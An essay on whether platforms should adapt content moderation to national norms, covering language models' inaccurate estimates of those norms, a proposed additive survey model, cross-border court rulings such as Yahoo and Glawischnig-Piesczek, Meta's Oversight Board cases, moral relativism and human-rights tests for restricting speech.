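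The models were considerably better at ranking societies by their norms on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest this is because people write more explicitly about cultural differences over vulgarity. A model's estimate of national views on sexual content may therefore be more useful than its estimate of views on insults, although nobody in the study rated posts.

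Asking in the local language raised the correlations only modestly, by 0.04 to 0.12. None of the models detected the real difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people answered the same Arabic questionnaire. All four models also rated behaviour as less acceptable than people did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points on a six-point scale, so a moderator who relied on them would tend to be too strict.

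When the researchers did not name a society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their answers for the United States. For the fourth, the United States was the second-closest match. A company that asks a model whether a post is appropriate, without saying for whom, may therefore get roughly the model's estimate of what Americans think.

Studies of broader moral values also find uneven accuracy. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates with survey answers from 90,802 people in 48 nations. The estimates were least accurate for non-Western populations, especially in the Middle East. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, an earlier account of the work, reports that GPT models overestimated how much people value care and underestimated how much they value purity. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi,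 Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) reports an average correlation with survey answers of 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the rest. These correlations are much higher than 0.33, but that may be partly because some differences between topics are easy to predict. For example, people everywhere object to bribery more than to divorce.

A single correction for each country is unlikely to fix the model's errors, because *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) found that they vary by subject. The model's answers on private life and bioethics clustered around the views of rich Western countries, but its answers on political violence were more spread out. Newer models may be more accurate, but for now a company that wants to know what Algerians think has to ask them.

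### Two tables instead of one

Asking people about every case would take a very large survey. Suppose a company wants to know how appropriate people in each country would find each of five responses to each type of harm. With the 57 countries in Eriksson and colleagues' survey of metanorms and the 66 harms in Jiang and colleagues' survey, there are 57 × 66 × 5 = 18,810 combinations. At 50 ratings per combination, the company would need about 940,000 ratings.

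If metanorms about a platform's responses are domain-independent, the company can replace the full table with two smaller ones. The first lists how bad people in each country consider each harm and has 57 × 66 = 3,762 entries. The second lists how much people in each country favour each response in general and has 57 × 5 = 285 entries. Together they have 4,047 entries, 78% fewer than the full table. Adding a new harm would take 57 new entries instead of 285.

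To combine the tables, the company could use a simplified version of the model that Eriksson and colleagues used to separate responses from violations:

$$A_{c,h,r} = R_{c,r} + b_r S_{c,h}$$

*A* is how appropriate people in country *c* find response *r* to harm *h*. *S* is the harm's severity from the severity table, where 0 is average. *R* is the approval of that response to a harm of average severity, from the response table. The coefficient *b* is how quickly approval rises as harms get worse. It has one value per response, the same in every country, so it adds only five numbers. The model is additive because a country's general view of a response and the severity of the harm contribute separately.

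In this invented example, *b* is 0.8 for removal and 0.2 for labelling. In country P, *R* is 2.4 for removal and 3.0 for labelling. In country Q, it is 3.0 for removal and 2.7 for labelling. The insult could be the mocking caption on the funeral clip.

| Post | Country | Severity | Approval of removal | Approval of labelling | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | P | 0.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 | Label |
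| Insult | Q | −0.25 | 2.8 | 2.65 | Remove |
| Threat | P | 2 | 4.0 | 3.4 | Remove |
| Threat | Q | 2 | 4.6 | 3.1 | Remove |

People in P find the insult worse than people in Q do, but they prefer a milder response to it. A company that considered only severity would choose the harsher response in P and the milder one in Q, the reverse of what people in each country prefer. People in both countries prefer the same response to the threat.

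With the tables, a shared classifier would only have to recognise the type of harm. The company would then look up the country's severity and response entries to decide how soon to review the post and what to do with it. This fails if countries disagree about which posts belong to a type. If the man's sister posts the clip and one country considers it teasing while another considers it harassment, the classifier's single label will lead the company to the wrong row for one of them.

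Nobody has tested the additive model on online content. Among other things, it assumes that if people in Q favour removal more than people in P do, the difference is the same for all equally severe harms. In the 57-country survey, this kind of consistency was strong for gossip, modest for ostracism and apparently absent for doing nothing, which is the response platforms use most.

The model also assumes that approval rises with severity at the same rate everywhere, and that severity is all that matters about a harm. The second assumption is almost certainly wrong. A label may be a good response to a false rumour but useless for a sexual photo shared without permission. If people everywhere agree about which responses suit which harms, the company can add a third table with one entry for each combination of harm and response. That adds 66 × 5 = 330 entries and brings the total to 4,377, still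 less than a quarter of the full table.

The third table would not help if countries disagreed about which responses suit which harms. Schoenebeck and colleagues' survey of harassment suggests they might. Americans were unusually reluctant to remove insults but not rumours, even though they tended to consider both less harmful than people elsewhere did.

Existing data could not fill the tables. Jiang and colleagues surveyed eight countries, enough for at most 528 of the 3,762 severity entries, and their rescaling makes the scores hard to compare between countries. The 57-country survey covered only bystanders' responses, such as an angry remark, so all the entries for removal and labelling would need new data. A language model would be a poor substitute for human respondents, since the models that Rai and colleagues tested predicted sanctions where people expected none, and their answers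 varied less than people's.

A small survey could test whether the approach is worth pursuing. Researchers could ask people in ten countries to judge the severity of a dozen kinds of post and to rate five platform responses to each. They would then estimate the response table from six kinds of post and use it, with the severity ratings, to predict the response ratings for the other six. If those predictions were no more accurate than the world average for each response and kind of post, the company would need the full table.

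## Which country's rule applies when a post crosses a border

A policy-adaptive classifier can judge a post by any country's rule, but someone has to specify which country's rule to use. That is easy when the author, the people in the post and the readers all live in the same country. When they live in different countries, those countries may have different rules.

### One post under four arrangements

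Suppose a user in country A posts a photo of a funeral held by a religious group in country B, with a caption mocking how the mourners dress. Most people in A would leave such a post up, most people in B want it removed, and most people in C want a label on it. If the platform does nothing, the post will get 600 views in A, 100 in B and 300 in C.

| Arrangement | In A | In B | In C | Views treated as the viewer's country prefers | Views the post still gets |
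|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One global rule (here, A's) | visible | visible | visible | 600 | 1,000 |
| The strictest rule everywhere | removed | removed | removed | 100 | 0 |
| The viewer's local rule | visible | hidden | labelled | 1,000 | 900 |
| A shared minimum with local additions | visible | hidden | labelled | 1,000 | 900 |

The global rule under-protects people in B and C. Making C's label the global rule would have over-restricted A and still under-protected B. The strictest rule protects the mourners completely, but it over-restricts the author and 900 viewers whose countries would allow the post. It also gets worse as a platform enters more countries, because each new country can tighten the rule for everyone but none can loosen it.

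Applying the viewer's local rule protects an audience from being offended, but it does much less for someone whose reputation suffers among strangers. The mourners are still mocked in front of 900 people, and the platform has hidden the post from the people most likely to object.

A shared minimum gives the same result here, because mockery is not serious enough to violate it. The results would differ if the author urged readers to burn down the group's homes. If people in A hate the group and tolerate the post, the viewer's rule leaves it up in A, where the arsonists might live, while a shared minimum removes it everywhere. The drawback is that somebody has to set the minimum and overrule any country that disagrees.

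### How the strictest rule can win by default

The strictest rule can prevail without anyone choosing it. If a publisher can't tell where its readers are, and any of their communities can punish it, the publisher has to satisfy the community that takes offence most easily.

American courts faced this problem within a single country. The Child Online Protection Act of 1998 made it a crime for commercial websites to show minors harmful material, with harm judged partly by "contemporary community standards". Juries in different places would apply different standards, so a federal appeals court feared websites would have to put an age check in front of anything that "the most puritan of communities" might condemn.

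In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court held that relying on community standards did not by itself make the Child Online Protection Act too broad. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in the lead opinion that the act covered only material that was in some sense erotic and lacked serious value for minors, which left communities less to disagree about. He also argued that a publisher who sends material into a community must follow its standards, and that one who objects can choose a medium that reaches only certain places. Only two other justices joined that part of the opinion. The Court blocked enforcement of the act in 2004, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the case.

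Thomas's advice about choosing a medium is of little use on Facebook, where the company has far more control than the author over which countries a post reaches. Thomas also noted that the act's challengers had not produced any exhibit whose legality depended on which American community judged it. Such examples are probably easier to find across countries, since the eight-country survey of harmful content found wide disagreement about sexual material.

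### Hiding content in one country

A platform can follow several countries' rules at once by restricting content by location. An early test came in 2000, when two French groups sued Yahoo over auctions of Nazi memorabilia. A Paris court ordered the company to block users in France from the auctions and set a fine of around $13,300 for each day it didn't comply, according to Pinsent Masons' *Yahoo Nazi auctions case to be reheard*. The court reasoned that French law forbids displaying or selling anything that incites racism.

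Yahoo couldn't be sure which users were in France. Experts advising the Paris court estimated that the company could identify about 70% of French users by their internet addresses, and nearly 90% if it asked the others to declare their nationality.

Yahoo then asked a federal court in California to declare the order unenforceable in the United States, and the court did so. EDRi's *French anti-hate groups win case against Yahoo* quotes the court's reasoning that France may regulate speech in France but that an American court may not enforce a foreign order that violates the US Constitution.

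An appeals court dismissed the case in 2006 without settling that question. Three of the 11 judges thought the dispute was not yet ready for a decision and three others thought the court had no jurisdiction over the French groups, so the six outvoted the other five, according to the opening of the Ninth Circuit's *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme* (2006). The Supreme Court declined to review the case that May, according to UNODC's *Yahoo Inc v UEJF and LICRA*.

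Yahoo had meanwhile stopped allowing most Nazi memorabilia in its auctions. According to EDRi (2006), the judges who wanted to dismiss the case doubted that much remained in dispute unless the company changed its policy again. Whatever Yahoo's motive, a dispute about French viewers had ended with something close to the strictest rule applying everywhere, and American collectors could no longer use the auctions to buy items that were legal in the United States but illegal to sell in France.

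By 2019, courts were arguing about how effective a restriction has to be. Under the EU's "right to be forgotten", people can ask a search engine to remove certain results from searches for their name. Google did this only on its sites for EU countries, according to a case summary by 5RB, a London barristers' chambers. Someone in Paris could find the missing links by switching to the American site.

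The French data protection authority, CNIL, demanded that Google remove the links from every version of its search engine. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that EU law did not require this. Google still had to remove the links from the versions for all member states, and to discourage people inside the EU from reaching them through other versions, which anyone could open by typing a different web address.

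### Orders that reach other countries

Nine days later, the same court ruled on worldwide removal. A Facebook user had called Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian Green politician, "corrupt", a "lousy traitor" and a "fascist", according to The Week's *European countries can order Facebook to remove illegal content worldwide, court says*. An Austrian court found the post defamatory. Facebook hid it from viewers in Austria but objected to the rest of the order, which also covered identical and equivalent posts, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2019) explains.

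The Court of Justice of the European Union announced in its press release *Judgment in Case C-18/18 Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019) that EU law does not prevent an order to remove a post from applying worldwide, within the limits of international law. National courts may also order the removal of identical posts and, in certain circumstances, equivalent ones.

Reed Smith's *Monitoring online content* (2019) reports critics' claims that the ruling lets the most censorious member states set speech standards for the world and that it contradicts the Google decision. The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the Google decision concerns what EU law requires of a search engine, while the later ruling concerns what EU law allows national courts to order.

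The worry about censorship is harder to answer. In the mocked funeral example, a court in B could make the platform remove the photo in A, where most people accept it. But hiding it only in B would leave the mourners exposed to 900 viewers elsewhere. Whether a worldwide order is needed therefore depends on where the harm occurs. An Austrian politician's reputation matters mainly among Austrians, so hiding the insults in Austria would probably have repaired most of the damage.

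The Delhi High Court took a different approach in October 2019, in a defamation case brought by the yoga teacher Swami Ramdev. It ordered platforms to remove material worldwide if users had uploaded it from India, but only to hide it from viewers in India if users had uploaded it abroad. Under that rule, a court in B could have the post in the funeral example removed for viewers in A only if the author had uploaded it from B.

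In May 2024, Australia's Federal Court refused to extend a temporary order requiring X to hide a video of a Sydney church stabbing from users everywhere. X had already hidden it from viewers in Australia. The country's online safety regulator argued that Australians could still see it through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be somewhere else. The judge was unwilling to let an Australian official decide what people in other countries could watch.

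The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, leaves national differences in place. Content is illegal under the Act if it breaks EU law or any member state's law that is compatible with EU law. An authority that orders a removal must limit the order's territory to what is strictly necessary. In principle, the order covers only the authority's own country, unless EU law itself forbids the content or the rights at stake require a wider order.

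A post can therefore be illegal in Austria and legal in Denmark, while terrorist propaganda is illegal in both. This resembles a shared minimum to which each country adds its own rules. The act does not stop a company from removing the post in Denmark under the company's own rules, which may be simpler than keeping track of 27 legal systems.

### Meta's global rules

Meta applies one set of rules worldwide. If a post breaks only a local law, Meta restricts it where that law applies. These local restrictions come from legislatures and courts, so a social norm that isn't law has no effect on what users see.

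When a platform changes a global rule, the change also applies in countries whose debates had nothing to do with it. In January 2025, Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct, particularly about immigration and gender. It argued that people should be able to post what others can say on television or in the US Congress, yet the new rules applied worldwide. In the same announcement, Meta said it would stop using outside fact-checkers, but only in the United States, so it evidently can vary its practice by country.

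A global rule can also go wrong when the people who write it think in one language. For years, Meta removed posts that used the Arabic word "shaheed" for anyone on its list of dangerous individuals, because it translated the word as "martyr" and treated it as praise. It did not apply its usual exceptions for news reports and neutral discussion, and each removal counted as a severe strike against the user.

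Meta asked its Oversight Board about this rule in 2023. The Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as "Shaheed"* (2024) explains that people also use "shaheed" for victims of violence and disasters or for soldiers who die for their country, and that some Muslim communities use it as a first name. Meta thought the word probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. Meta's list of dangerous individuals included everyone on several US government lists, so American foreign policy helped determine whom a newspaper in Amman could call a shaheed on Meta's platforms.

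The Oversight Board did not propose a separate rule for Arab countries. It recommended removing a post using "shaheed" only if the post broke another rule or contained one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a stated intention to carry or use one, or a reference to an attack that is on Meta's list. Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term "shaheed" (شهيد)* reports that the company tested this guidance on real posts from the countries where the word is common and agreed in July 2024 to adopt it in full.

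National rules would have helped less than a global correction, because Arabic speakers live all over the world and many other languages have borrowed the word. An exception for Egypt or Jordan would not have covered a family in Berlin mourning a cousin. The error was mostly about the word's meaning, and Meta could correct it for everyone at once.

Nudity is a harder case because people disagree about whether nudity itself is objectionable. In the Oversight Board's *Gender identity and nudity* (2023), Meta says it does not ultimately base its policy on public morals, because standards differ too widely across cultures to enforce at scale. It relies more on concerns about consent and sexual exploitation, although its published policy also mentions users who are sensitive to nudity.

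Those concerns still led to a rule that fits some cultures badly. The Oversight Board's *Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women* (2025) covers four posts showing bare-chested women. Two, apparently from visitors, showed Himba people in Namibia. A Brazilian political party posted the third, which showed Yanomami women. The fourth came from a German newspaper, which illustrated an article about a Mayan village in Mexico with a photo that appears to show a Karo woman from Ethiopia.

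All four posts broke Meta's ban on visible female nipples. Meta removed the Himba posts but made exceptions for the party and the newspaper, whose accounts were in a programme that gives some users extra review. The Board restored the Himba posts and agreed with Meta's decision to leave the Yanomami post up. A majority of the Board wanted the newspaper's photo removed because Mayans have no tradition of nudity and the photo misrepresented the Karo woman's culture. A minority thought the mix-up was trivial.

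The Board recommended that Meta publish an exception for nudity that reflects a socially accepted custom and does not misrepresent it. Meta would then apply the norms of the people in the picture, an arrangement that is not among the four in the table. This would suit the Himba, but viewers in countries with strict views on nudity would still see the photo. Decisions would also be slow, because specialists would have to review each case. In *Posts Containing Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women* (2025), last updated that August, Meta promises only to explore the change and notes that sensitivities vary across cultures.

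### Bluesky's country services

Bluesky's small national moderation services, which apply based on a user's location, are another form of local addition. Users cannot change the settings of these services, which do not list the labels they use. Even the busiest services apply few labels. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* counts 68 labels from the German service and 31 from the Turkish one, while the main service applied more than 18 million in 2025.

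The local services are also slow. In Turkey and Brazil, posts were up for days or weeks before a label hid them. For a few German posts, the delay was nearly a year, by which time nearly everyone in Germany who was going to see them had probably done so. The main service usually labels pornography within six seconds. The local delays were measured on only a few dozen posts, but they fit the researchers' conclusion that the local services react to legal demands and do not look for violations themselves.

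### Where the viewer's rule breaks down

A viewer's location is only a rough guide to their norms. Bluesky applies Turkey's restrictions to a German tourist spending a week in Istanbul and Germany's to a Turkish student spending years in Berlin. In the funeral example, hiding the photo in B does nothing for members of the mocked group who have emigrated to A, where they, their neighbours and their employers will see it. These emigrants may have to live with the mockery more directly than the mourners do. A platform could ask users which country's rule they want, but many would pick the most lenient one, and a government could demand to see their answers.

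Location errors add to the problem. The Paris experts expected Yahoo to recognise only 70% of French users from internet addresses alone. At that rate, 30 of the 100 viewers in B would still see the photo. If the platform also mistook 2% of the viewers in A and C for people in B, it would wrongly hide the photo from 18 people. They would make up about a fifth of the 88 people blocked, because so few of the viewers are in B. Location databases have presumably improved since 2000, but viewers can still get around them with a VPN.

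Users can also copy a post before the platform hides it, and Glawischnig-Piesczek argued for a broad order because anyone can repost what a platform removes. Software can find identical copies fairly easily. Equivalent posts are harder because, as Reed Smith notes, they are illegal for their message rather than their exact words, so critics expect people will have to judge them. For example, a mourner in B might repost the photo and its caption to condemn them, which reverses the message without changing the words.

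Finally, a platform that follows local rules gives power to whoever writes them. A government that wants to silence a critic can present its demand as a defence of national morals, and that demand can look identical to one that reflects what most people in the country want. The Oversight Board warns that governments have sometimes invoked public morals to violate the rights of minorities.

The form of a demand can suggest whether it enforces a norm or censors. Of the 31 labels from Bluesky's Turkish service, 25 hid whole accounts. Hiding an account blocks everything its owner writes, including posts that break no norm, so it is harder to defend as enforcing a norm about some kind of content than hiding a single post would be. However, an account might post little except illegal material, and the researchers do not describe what these accounts had posted, so the labels do not prove censorship.

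A company could also compare a demand with independent surveys of what people in the country disapprove of. If officials say that the public cannot tolerate jokes about the president, but only one respondent in ten wants such jokes removed, the company has good reason to doubt the claim. However, people who fear punishment for their opinions may not give their real views in a survey.

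## Whether differing norms justify differing rules

Suppose a reliable survey confirms that most people in a country want jokes about the president removed. The company still has to decide whether it ought to remove them. People who want local rules often think that it should, for roughly these reasons:

1. Populations differ in their norms about what people may post.
2. A rule is legitimate for a population only if it fits that population's norms.
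3. Therefore, no single standard is legitimate for every population.

"Legitimate" here means that the platform is entitled to enforce the rule and users have good reason to comply with it, even if they would have preferred a different one.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because one rule can fit populations that differ. In the ten-country experiment, removing the hateful post everywhere would have matched the majority view in each country. The argument needs a stronger first premise, that for some posts no single rule fits everyone. The surveys make this plausible for subjects such as nudity and marijuana, but then the conclusion applies only to those subjects. A shared rule against child exploitation could still be legitimate everywhere.

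### Different facts or different values

Some apparent moral disagreements stem from different circumstances. The philosopher David Wong (1998), in *Descriptive relativism*, notes that societies may hold the same values but have to apply them differently because they live under different conditions. For example, a rumour about child kidnappers might be deadly in a country where mobs have attacked strangers over such stories, but merely silly elsewhere. A company with a single rule against rumours likely to get someone hurt could remove it in the first country and leave it up in the others.

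Wong also gives the relativist's reply that this explanation fails for many disputes, such as those over eating animals or the moral status of a foetus. It only partly explains disputes over blasphemy. Two people might disagree about a cartoon of a prophet because only one of them believes that God exists and is offended by it. Their disagreement is more about religion than values, but a platform cannot settle it.

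The philosopher Philippa Foot gave another argument for underlying agreement, which is that not just anything can count as rude. If we were told that a society considered breathing rude, we would suspect a bad translation. The same holds for moral terms such as "courage", so there are limits to how far societies can disagree. But warriors and pacifists can both admire courage while having very different acts in mind. Likewise, people in the 90-society survey gave similar reasons for disapproving of behaviour but set different limits, and a moderation rule has to set a limit.

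### From disagreement to toleration

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) distinguishes several kinds of moral relativism. Descriptive relativism is the claim that societies disagree deeply about morals and that these disagreements matter more than their agreements. Metaethical relativism is the claim that a moral judgement is true or justified only relative to a group's traditions, convictions or practices. "Mocking mourners is wrong" could then be true in one country and false in another. Wong's *Moral relativism* (1998) defines normative relativism as the view that it is wrong to judge or interfere with people who have adopted a different morality.

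Surveys can support only descriptive relativism, and philosophers generally agree that metaethical relativism does not follow directly from it. When two societies disagree, people in one may be mistaken, or further argument might bring them to agree. Many societies once accepted slavery, and few people now conclude that slavery was right for those societies.

Metaethical relativism doesn't establish a duty of toleration. A rule that nobody should interfere with another society's morals is a universal moral rule, of the kind that metaethical relativists reject. If they treat toleration as one more local value, it binds only the societies that hold it. A company from a society that believes in spreading free speech would then do nothing wrong, by its own standards, in spreading it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers think that toleration doesn't follow from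 relativism. Some studies find that relativists are more tolerant on average, but this doesn't show that toleration follows from relativism.

Relativism also does not settle whose standards apply. Agent relativists judge a person by the standards of that person's group, so they would judge a user in Stockholm who mocks a funeral in Addis Ababa by Swedish standards. Appraiser relativists, who are more common among philosophers, hold that the standards of the person judging apply. A reviewer in California could then apply Californian standards to everyone, which advocates of local rules complain about.

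The argument may still feel natural because many people are relativists about some disputes. In experiments, people were more likely to say that only one side of a moral disagreement could be right when they thought both sides came from the same culture. But anyone defending the second premise needs a better reason than relativism.

### The case for local fit

People who write rules tend to see their own customs as common sense. *Content Moderation Futures* describes six workshops that Lindsay Blackwell held in 2022 with 33 people who work on content moderation in companies, universities and non-profits. One participant, a journalist, said that people in the United States write most of the policies, although most users live elsewhere. A Twitter researcher said that "intimate imagery" means different things in Saudi Arabia and Finland. A rule against sharing intimate images without consent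 could therefore cover a photo of a woman without her headscarf in Saudi Arabia but only nudity in Finland, even if people in both countries supported the rule as written.

Another participant, who moderates an online community, described a swear word that is unacceptable in the United States but ordinary in Australia. Removing it would impose an American norm on Australians, while leaving it up would expose other members to a word that many of them find misogynistic. The moderator has to favour one group, and a single global rule favours the same group every time.

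Local people also know things that outsiders don't. Meta misunderstood the word "shaheed" for years, although Arabic speakers could have explained it. Unlike the policy team in California, local people also have to live with the results if a post sets neighbours against one another.

Blackwell's participants were mostly Western, white and highly educated, and she recruited many of them through her own contacts. Their accounts are good evidence of how companies write rules but weaker evidence of what people in Riyadh want. Still, this case for local fit depends only on outsiders understanding Saudi life less well than Saudis do, which is much easier to believe than that Saudi norms are right for Saudis.

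Differing norms are a strong argument for asking local people, but it is less clear that they justify doing whatever most of those people say. Susan Benesch, who directs the Dangerous Speech Project, considered a compromise in which a company uses universal definitions but moderates differently in different cultures. She saw a difficulty in this because users sometimes have "what we consider terrible ideas". The alternative, as she put it, is for over-educated elites from a few countries to impose their ideas on the global majority.

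### What a majority cannot authorise

Suppose most people in a country despise a religious minority. They see nothing wrong with posts that call its members vermin, and they want the platform to remove the minority's own posts about its festivals. A rule that protects the minority doesn't fit the country's norms, but it is hard to believe that this makes the rule illegitimate. If the rule is legitimate, the second premise is false.

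A defender of local fit might reply that the minority is part of the population too, so a rule that silences it doesn't fit the whole population. But the majority rejects the alternative, so that rule doesn't fit the whole population either. The defender could apply the premise to each group and demand separate rules for the majority and the minority. The minority will have dissenters of its own, however, and the division ends only when every user has a private rule. Critics of relativism similarly accuse anthropologists of picturing cultures as separate, uniform blocks, like the shapes in a Mondrian painting, when the world looks more like an animated Jackson Pollock.

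Minorities are also the subject on which populations disagree most, at least in the D3CODE ratings of offensive comments. Davani and colleagues measured how far the majority verdicts of eight regions spread around their average. The spread was 0.47 for comments that mentioned a religion, gender identity or sexual orientation, 0.41 for comments chosen because they had divided earlier annotators, and 0.31 for comments with moral language. A company that adopted local rules wherever regions disagreed most would often let majorities decide what people may say about minorities. The researchers warn against basing policy on such differences and don't regard any group's labels as more correct than another's.

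A survey average also does not amount to consent. A person who calls a religious joke "extremely inappropriate" has not said that a company should delete it, just as someone can find adultery disgraceful without wanting the police to investigate it. Nobody told participants in the surveys of everyday norms that their answers might lead to a rule. People who were not surveyed cannot challenge an average in the way that voters who lose an election can campaign to reverse the result.

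Some of Blackwell's participants thought that legitimacy comes from how a company makes and enforces a rule. A product manager at Meta said that people don't have to agree with every decision, but "they have to respect the process by which we made them". Blackwell connects this with research on procedural justice, which suggests that people comply more readily with authorities they consider legitimate. On this view, a rule can be legitimate for people whose norms it doesn't fit if they had a hearing and can appeal. However, a procedure that seems fair can also make people accept a bad rule, so their willingness to comply doesn't prove that the rule is justified.

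### The human-rights test

In 1947, while the United Nations was debating universal human rights, the American Anthropological Association stated that moral values are relative to cultures and that nobody can show one culture's values to be better than another's. Governments went ahead with universal rights anyway. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which 170 states had ratified by 2018, guarantees freedom of expression in Article 19 and sets conditions for restricting it.

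The UN Human Rights Committee, the group of experts that monitors the treaty, explains these conditions in *General comment No. 34* (2011). The table applies that explanation to an invented law that would cover the clip of the man at the funeral.

| Condition | What the state must show | A law covering the funeral clip |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | A public law, precise enough for people to know what it forbids | "Do not offend" is too vague, but "do not film private funerals without the family's consent" might pass |
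| Legitimate aim | An aim listed in the treaty: others' rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals | Protecting the man's privacy |
| Necessity | A direct connection between the speech and the threat, and no way to prevent the harm without restricting speech | Strangers are identifying and harassing him because of the clip |
| Proportionality | The least intrusive measure that would work, in proportion to the interest at stake | Blurring his face may be enough, and prison would be far too much |

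Under the test, a social norm can rarely justify a restriction by itself. The UN Human Rights Committee holds that Article 19 covers even deeply offensive expression, and that states may not base restrictions on traditional, religious or other customary law. A state may restrict speech to protect morals, but only on principles "not deriving exclusively from a single tradition". A ban on an image would therefore fail the test if the reasons for it came only from the country's own religion, even if 90% of the population condemned the image.

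Article 20, by contrast, requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. These prohibitions must also meet the conditions of Article 19. The treaty therefore requires states to forbid some speech and bars them from forbidding other speech, whatever most of their citizens think. States may choose whether to restrict speech that falls into neither category.

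In *Report of the Special Rapporteur*, David Kaye (2018), then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, proposed that platforms adopt the same test. According to Douek (2018), it was the first UN report to examine the regulation of user-generated content. Facebook's founder had recently said he hoped the company could better reflect "the values of the community in different places". Kaye answered that human rights law already provides the process and standards for this. He thought national laws were unsuitable for a company that wants common rules for users in many countries, and that appeals to "community" needs were too vague and self-serving.

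Since companies don't pass laws, Kaye had to adapt the conditions. Legality becomes a requirement that rules be clear enough for users to predict which posts will break them. To show necessity and proportionality, a company would publish data and example cases that explain how it judges severity and when it uses a milder response, such as a warning. Following these standards also helps a company push back against a censoring government, because it can cite a treaty that the government may have signed.

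Kaye recommended consulting indigenous groups around the world about nudity and employing cultural and language experts in every market. He also warned that automated tools built on the understandings of a company's home country could discriminate against users elsewhere. Local people would help decide what a post means and what harm it might do, but the test would be the same everywhere. A year later, *Governments and Internet companies fail to meet challenges of online hate* (2019), from the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression, made the same proposal for moderating hate speech.

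### The margin of appreciation

European judges have given local morals more weight. In 1971, British police seized copies of *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish guide for schoolchildren with a section on sex, and a London court convicted its British publisher, Richard Handyside, of obscenity. Handyside argued that the seizure and conviction violated his freedom of expression under the European Convention on Human Rights, whose test for restricting speech is much like the covenant's.

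Handyside lost his case in the European Court of Human Rights in 1976, by 13 votes to one. The judges found no "uniform European conception of morals", and thought that national authorities, being in constant contact with life in their own countries, were usually better placed than an international judge to say what morals required there. They therefore left each state a margin of appreciation, or some freedom to decide for itself whether a restriction is necessary.

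The margin has limits, because the European Court of Human Rights has the final say on both the aim of a restriction and the need for it. In the same judgment, the Court insisted that freedom of expression also protects ideas that "offend, shock or disturb" the state or any part of the population. Foster, in *Fifty years after Handyside*, still describes the margin that the Court allowed as wide. Translations of the book circulated freely in most of the Council of Europe's member states, but the judges did not think this made Britain's decision a violation. Judge Mosler, the only dissenter on this point, objected that the authorities had stopped less than 10% of the print run. He thought the measures therefore could not have protected young people and were not necessary.

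A company that adopted this approach could use surveys of norms to decide how much local variation to allow. It could allow more on marijuana sales, which countries rank very differently, than on terrorism, which they all rank near the top. But the Court deferred to Britain because British officials lived among the people whose morals they were judging. That reason doesn't easily apply to Meta, whose executives mostly don't live among the people they make rules for. If Meta deferred to national governments instead, it would need someone independent to check their claims, as the European judges do. The Oversight Board reviews too few cases to do this routinely.

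The UN Human Rights Committee rejects the margin of appreciation and requires a state to demonstrate the precise threat behind each restriction. But *Application of the margin of appreciation doctrine in freedom of expression* notes that the Committee has used the doctrine implicitly. In a 1982 case about Finnish programmes on homosexuality, for example, it allowed the authorities some discretion because it saw no universal standard of public morals.

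### Treaties written for states

Neither treaty binds Meta. The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights ask companies to respect human rights, but Kaye acknowledges that the principles are not binding. He argues that companies should follow them anyway because they play an enormous role in public life. States must protect people's freedom of expression from interference by private actors, but this obligation affects platforms only through national law.

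A company also differs from a state in ways that affect the test. It can't imprison anyone, and a user whose post it deletes may be able to publish it elsewhere. Platforms hide spam and clickbait every day, but a government would have trouble showing that a ban on clickbait was necessary. Kaye lets companies take account of a platform's size, structure and function. This flexibility is sensible because a knitting forum should be able to exclude arguments about abortion, but a large platform could use it to justify almost any rule by describing its function to suit the rule.

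The standards are also less universal than they appear. China and Saudi Arabia had not ratified the covenant when Kaye counted its 170 members, and the United States ratified it with a reservation about Article 20. Legal critics doubt that ordinary methods of treaty interpretation support the Committee's requirement that morals come from more than one tradition. They also point out that the Committee has never made clear when a moral standard meets that requirement.

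Two people could honestly apply the Committee's test to nudity and reach opposite decisions, depending on whether they require traditions to agree on the general idea or on the details. A great many traditions have rules about covering the body, but they disagree about which parts to cover, and on whom. If agreement on the general idea is enough, a ban on some nudity would pass easily, and a state could ban pictures of bare-chested Himba women. If the traditions must agree on the details, hardly any rule about nudity would pass.

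### A cartoon in country K

The approaches conflict most sharply over blasphemy. In the earlier example of countries J and K, 70% of people in K considered jokes about religion a violation. Suppose one of the other 30% posts a cartoon mocking the founder of K's main religion, then another mocking the god of a small religion. Few people in K mind the second cartoon. Another user urges people to burn down the small religion's temple, and most people in K are indifferent.

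| Post | Following K's majority | The Committee's reading of the covenant | The reasoning in *Handyside* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon about the main religion | Hidden in K | Stays up | K may restrict it, subject to review |
| Cartoon about the small religion | Stays up | Stays up | K may restrict it, subject to review |
| Call to burn the temple | Stays up in K | Removed | K may restrict it, subject to review |

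A company that followed K's majority would protect the religion that least needs it. The UN Human Rights Committee considers bans on disrespect for religion incompatible with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights unless the speech amounts to incitement under Article 20. It also forbids blasphemy laws that favour one religion over another or punish criticism of religious leaders and doctrine.

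The European judges have been more willing to let a majority's feelings count. In 1994, they upheld Austria's seizure of a satirical film about God, partly because most people in the region where a cinema planned to show it were Catholic. Under *Handyside*, K may also do nothing about the call to burn the temple, because the judges said the convention's free-speech article never obliges a state to restrict speech. They have since relied on other articles to protect minorities. In 2020, they ruled against Lithuania, whose authorities had refused to investigate hateful Facebook comments about a photo of two men kissing.

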